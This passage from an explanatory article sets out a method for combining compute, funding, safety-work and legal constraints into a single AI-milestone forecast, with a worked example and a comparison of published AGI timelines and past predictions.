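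Even with political support, a federal speed limit would take time. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and in his November essay he named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, was much narrower than a speed limit. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though Anthropic later promised to revise that part. A laboratory milestone due in early 2028 could easily come before any legal waiting period takes effect.

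## Combining the constraints in one forecast

Chips, money, safety work and laws can all delay the same milestone. Adding up the separate delays slightly underestimates the total when the constraints act independently, and greatly overestimates it when they hold up the same work at the same time. It is safer to estimate the overall pace of development under all the constraints first, then convert that pace into a single delay in months.

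### The steps

The forecast starts with the milestone and the baseline, which is the number of months until the milestone if recent progress continues. It should leave out any constraint that was already slowing progress when METR measured the trend, unless that constraint changes, such as a memory shortage that gets worse. Developers were short of chip packaging and ran jailbreak classifiers during part of that period, so the four-month doubling time already reflects some of the slowdown from both. OpenAI introduced its heavier monitoring after most of METR's measurements, so the forecast should include the slowdown from that monitoring.

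The forecaster next expresses each remaining rate reduction as the fraction of the overall pace that it leaves, and multiplies the fractions. This works when the constraints are independent, but not when they act on inputs whose effects add up. One version of Whitfill and colleagues' model includes human researchers as well as compute. If both grow half as fast, so does the time horizon, but multiplying one half by one half would give a quarter. They consider it plausible that growth in compute and staff would slow together. Linked inputs like these should be combined into a single fraction before multiplying.

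The next step is to add the halts, counting overlapping delays only once. If a security review stops a training run for four weeks, and late chips would have stopped it for three of those weeks anyway, the run loses four weeks instead of seven. A halt at one company counts only to the extent that it delays the frontier, which depends on how close its rivals are and whether they stop too.

Finally, include any acceleration that the trend does not already contain. The whole calculation is

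months to the milestone = B / (s₁ × s₂ × … × a) + H

where B is the baseline in months, each s is the fraction of the pace that one constraint leaves, a is the factor by which new help from AI raises the pace, and H is the total length of the halts.

This formula does not account for a ceiling. A milestone above the ceiling arrives on the date the formula gives or soon after the ceiling is lifted, whichever is later.

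### A worked example

This example illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The milestone is a time horizon of one working month, 13.5 months away at the recent pace. Suppose compute accounts for half of progress and doubles 30% fewer times a year than before. Progress then continues at 85% of the recent pace. Suppose also that safety and security work at every frontier developer reduces that remaining pace by 5%, and that all of these developers stop for one month.

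| Step | Calculation | Months to the milestone | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.5 | 13.5 | None |
| Slower growth of compute | 13.5 / 0.85 | 15.9 | 2.4 |
| More safety and security work | 13.5 / (0.85 × 0.95) | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| One-month halt | 16.7 + 1 | 17.7 | 4.2 |
| AI raises the pace by a further 20% | 16.7 / 1.2 + 1 | 14.9 | 1.4 |

The extra help from AI offsets two thirds of the delay, and a further acceleration of 34% would offset the rest. There is some evidence for an acceleration of that size. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates from METR's study that progress at Anthropic has been 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. One version of the calculation assumes that the factor was only 1.2 in May. An increase from 1.2 to 1.7 would raise the pace by about 40% in six months, and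 METR's public measurements up to the spring could not have captured it.

That figure is too uncertain to put directly into the formula, because it covers one company and relies on METR's rough guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The 12-fold speedup that staff report is even less suitable as a value for *a*, because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

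The delay also depends on when each constraint begins. If compute growth slows only after six months, progress continues at the normal rate for those six months, and the remaining 7.5 months of progress take 8.8 months. Slower compute growth then causes a delay of 1.3 months instead of 2.4.

Other plausible inputs give very different answers. With fractions of 0.95 and 0.98, no halt and 20% more help from AI, the milestone arrives 1.4 months early. With fractions of 0.7 and 0.9, a three-month halt and no extra help, it arrives almost 11 months late. A forecaster should therefore repeat the calculation with a range of values for each input and report the spread of results.

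### An unlikely but long halt

An international ban could stop frontier development for years. Suppose a ten-year halt has a 10% chance of starting before the milestone. This possibility adds one year (10% of ten years) to the mean date. The median hardly changes, because half of the outcomes the halt affects would have come after the median anyway, so only about 5% of all outcomes move from before the median to after it.

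This forecast assumes a bell-shaped distribution with a median of 17.7 months, taken from the worked example, and about two thirds of outcomes within six months of it. Including the possible halt raises the mean from 17.7 months to 29.7, but the median only to about 18.5. The date by which the forecaster is 95% sure the milestone will have arrived moves from 28 months away to more than 11 years away.

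Someone planning for the likely case can use the median and mention the halt separately, but an investor who would lose money with each year of delay needs the mean.

Even without such a halt, AI forecasts tend to have a longer tail toward late dates. The AI Futures Project projects that compute and the research workforce will grow more slowly in later years, which spreads out the late dates. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The last two dates are 11 years apart, compared with seven for the first two. The essay lists a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028 among the reasons for a later date.

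### What published forecasts assume

A conditional forecast dates a milestone on the assumption that something else does or does not happen. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A company has SAR roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

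The group's methods give a range of dates for SAR. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's main model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May makes the date later. METR's report influenced the group more than any other evidence, so an error in METR's estimate could shift several of these dates.

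The condition on the AI Futures Project's dates excludes pauses and legal limits but not shortages. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group expected slower growth in both training compute and human labour. Its dates therefore already account for scarce chips, but anyone using them should add the effect of a deliberate slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues instead exclude a self-sustaining acceleration through software alone, so part of the gap between the two groups' dates comes from these different exclusions.

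A forecaster can turn a conditional forecast into an overall one by weighting the cases where the condition does and doesn't hold by their probabilities. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it from arriving by then. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. This moves the median date past the end of 2027, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

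The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asks when an event will happen, whatever delays occur along the way, as does the forecasting website Metaculus. The forecasts they collect should already account for shortages, pauses and wars, so adding a separate delay for these would count them twice.

Over the summer, the forecast AGI dates on Metaculus and Kalshi, a prediction market, kept moving later despite continued news of rapid progress. Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, offers the theory that forecasters may have already been expecting companies or governments to slow development. A change in who was forecasting could also have moved the dates later.

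### Current dates and what they refer to

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Allows for a deliberate slowdown? | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Yes | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Yes | July 2026 |
| *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | Not specified | June 2026 |
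| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Yes | April to May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, top forecasters | AGI | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | Yes | April to May 2026 |

These dates are for different milestones, so the gaps between them don't measure how much people disagree about the speed of AI. About the same number of people answered each of the two Metaculus questions, but the resulting dates are four years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Every forecast in the table except the AI Futures Project's predates METR's November study, so newer evidence may explain part of the gap between its date and the others.

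The institute's dates are also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median only if that happens. If these figures were one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%, so the overall median would be later than 2050.

Real disagreement is easier to see when forecasters use the same milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Without any effort to slow down, he would be surprised if AI had not come close to SAR by the end of 2028. His view differs from that of Lifland and colleagues by months, though the table might suggest that experts are decades apart.

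Widespread use may come years after any of these milestones. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would be doing at least half of them within ten years. A forecaster who starts from 2034 and adds ten years would put widespread use in the 2040s, even without expecting the technology itself to develop slowly.

### Whether earlier predictions of a slowdown came true

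Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reports that in November 2024 some people in the industry thought AI was running into a wall and that larger models were bringing smaller gains. Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal software company Spellbook, argued that developers who relied on language data alone would hit a wall. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face thought that just making models bigger was bound to reach a limit. Sam Altman denied that there was a wall.

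The critics were partly right about pretraining, since GPT-5.2 predicted text only about as well as the much older GPT-4. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning brought large gains.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, the leading score rose from about 10% to 25%. The paper attributes the gains mainly to better methods, with little need for larger training runs. Most of the evidence came from questions with answers that are easy to check, so the critics' case was stronger for other kinds of work.

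Villalobos and colleagues predicted a data shortage between 2026 and 2032, and it is too early to judge that prediction because the first year of the window is only nearly over. The prediction may prove correct about text and still be a poor guide to the pace of AI, as was the prediction that pretraining would hit a wall.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the growth of time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. At Anthropic, the index instead sped up through October. OpenAI's results show no obvious slowdown either. In March its agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of those that would take four to eight. This higher success rate on tasks twice as long suggests that the horizon at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months, though the company's changing mix of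 tasks makes the comparison rough. Growth could also still slow in 2027, as the forecast allows.

Some forecasters may have expected too little acceleration. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that most routes to fully automated AI research before 2028 would need a fairly large breakthrough. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That looks too low after METR's study, but METR's range is too wide to clearly refute it.

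### A forecast that ran too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that ends in superhuman AI. Its detailed predictions make it unusually easy to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

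The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%. The forecasters, who were grading their own work, preferred the lower figures.

The scenario was too fast on most of its early numbers. At 65% of its speed, the final stretch from full automation of coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. But according to Lifland and colleagues, the estimated speedup from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario by November, and that speedup matters a great deal for what happens next.

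The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it was more likely than not, were somewhat later, but critics also often treated 2027 as the median. In a lopsided distribution, the most likely year can come well before the median.

The group then changed its dates several times. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that an update in December 2025 put superintelligence in 2034. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August update made the group's dates slightly earlier. Less than three months later, METR's study surprised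 the group, because even its most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

### Recurring errors

People who predict a slowdown often mistake a limit on one method for a limit on AI as a whole, as some did in late 2024. Before lowering their estimate of the overall pace, forecasters should ask what developers would do instead, how much it would cost and how soon it would work. Sometimes there will be no good substitute, as with memory chips over the next year.

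Forecasters who expect fast progress can be too quick to assume that benchmark results carry over to real work. Naam estimates that at 80% success, the time horizon on actual work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from the Epoch index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Choosing the wrong starting point can therefore change a forecast date by far more than the constraints in the worked example do. But Naam's figures describe a different milestone, because in that example a model has to reach the milestone in a developer's tests.

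A vague milestone makes it hard for either side of a forecasting disagreement to learn from its mistakes. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. Without those steps, observers could not tell from the prediction whether Anthropic was on schedule.

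Both sides can also overreact to the newest evidence. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A large change may have been reasonable, since the result was very unlikely under his group's model. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, but thinks many people should have updated sooner and worries that some are now updating too much. Small errors in the estimated acceleration produce large errors in the forecast date, so a forecaster should check how far the date would move if the true value of METR's figure were 1.3 or 3.

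People sometimes judge a conditional forecast as if it were unconditional. If governments halted frontier development for most of 2027 and SAR did not arrive, Lifland and colleagues' forecast of the technology would remain untested, because its condition would have failed. Forecasters could learn from such a year only if they had recorded the chance of a halt separately from the pace they expected without one.
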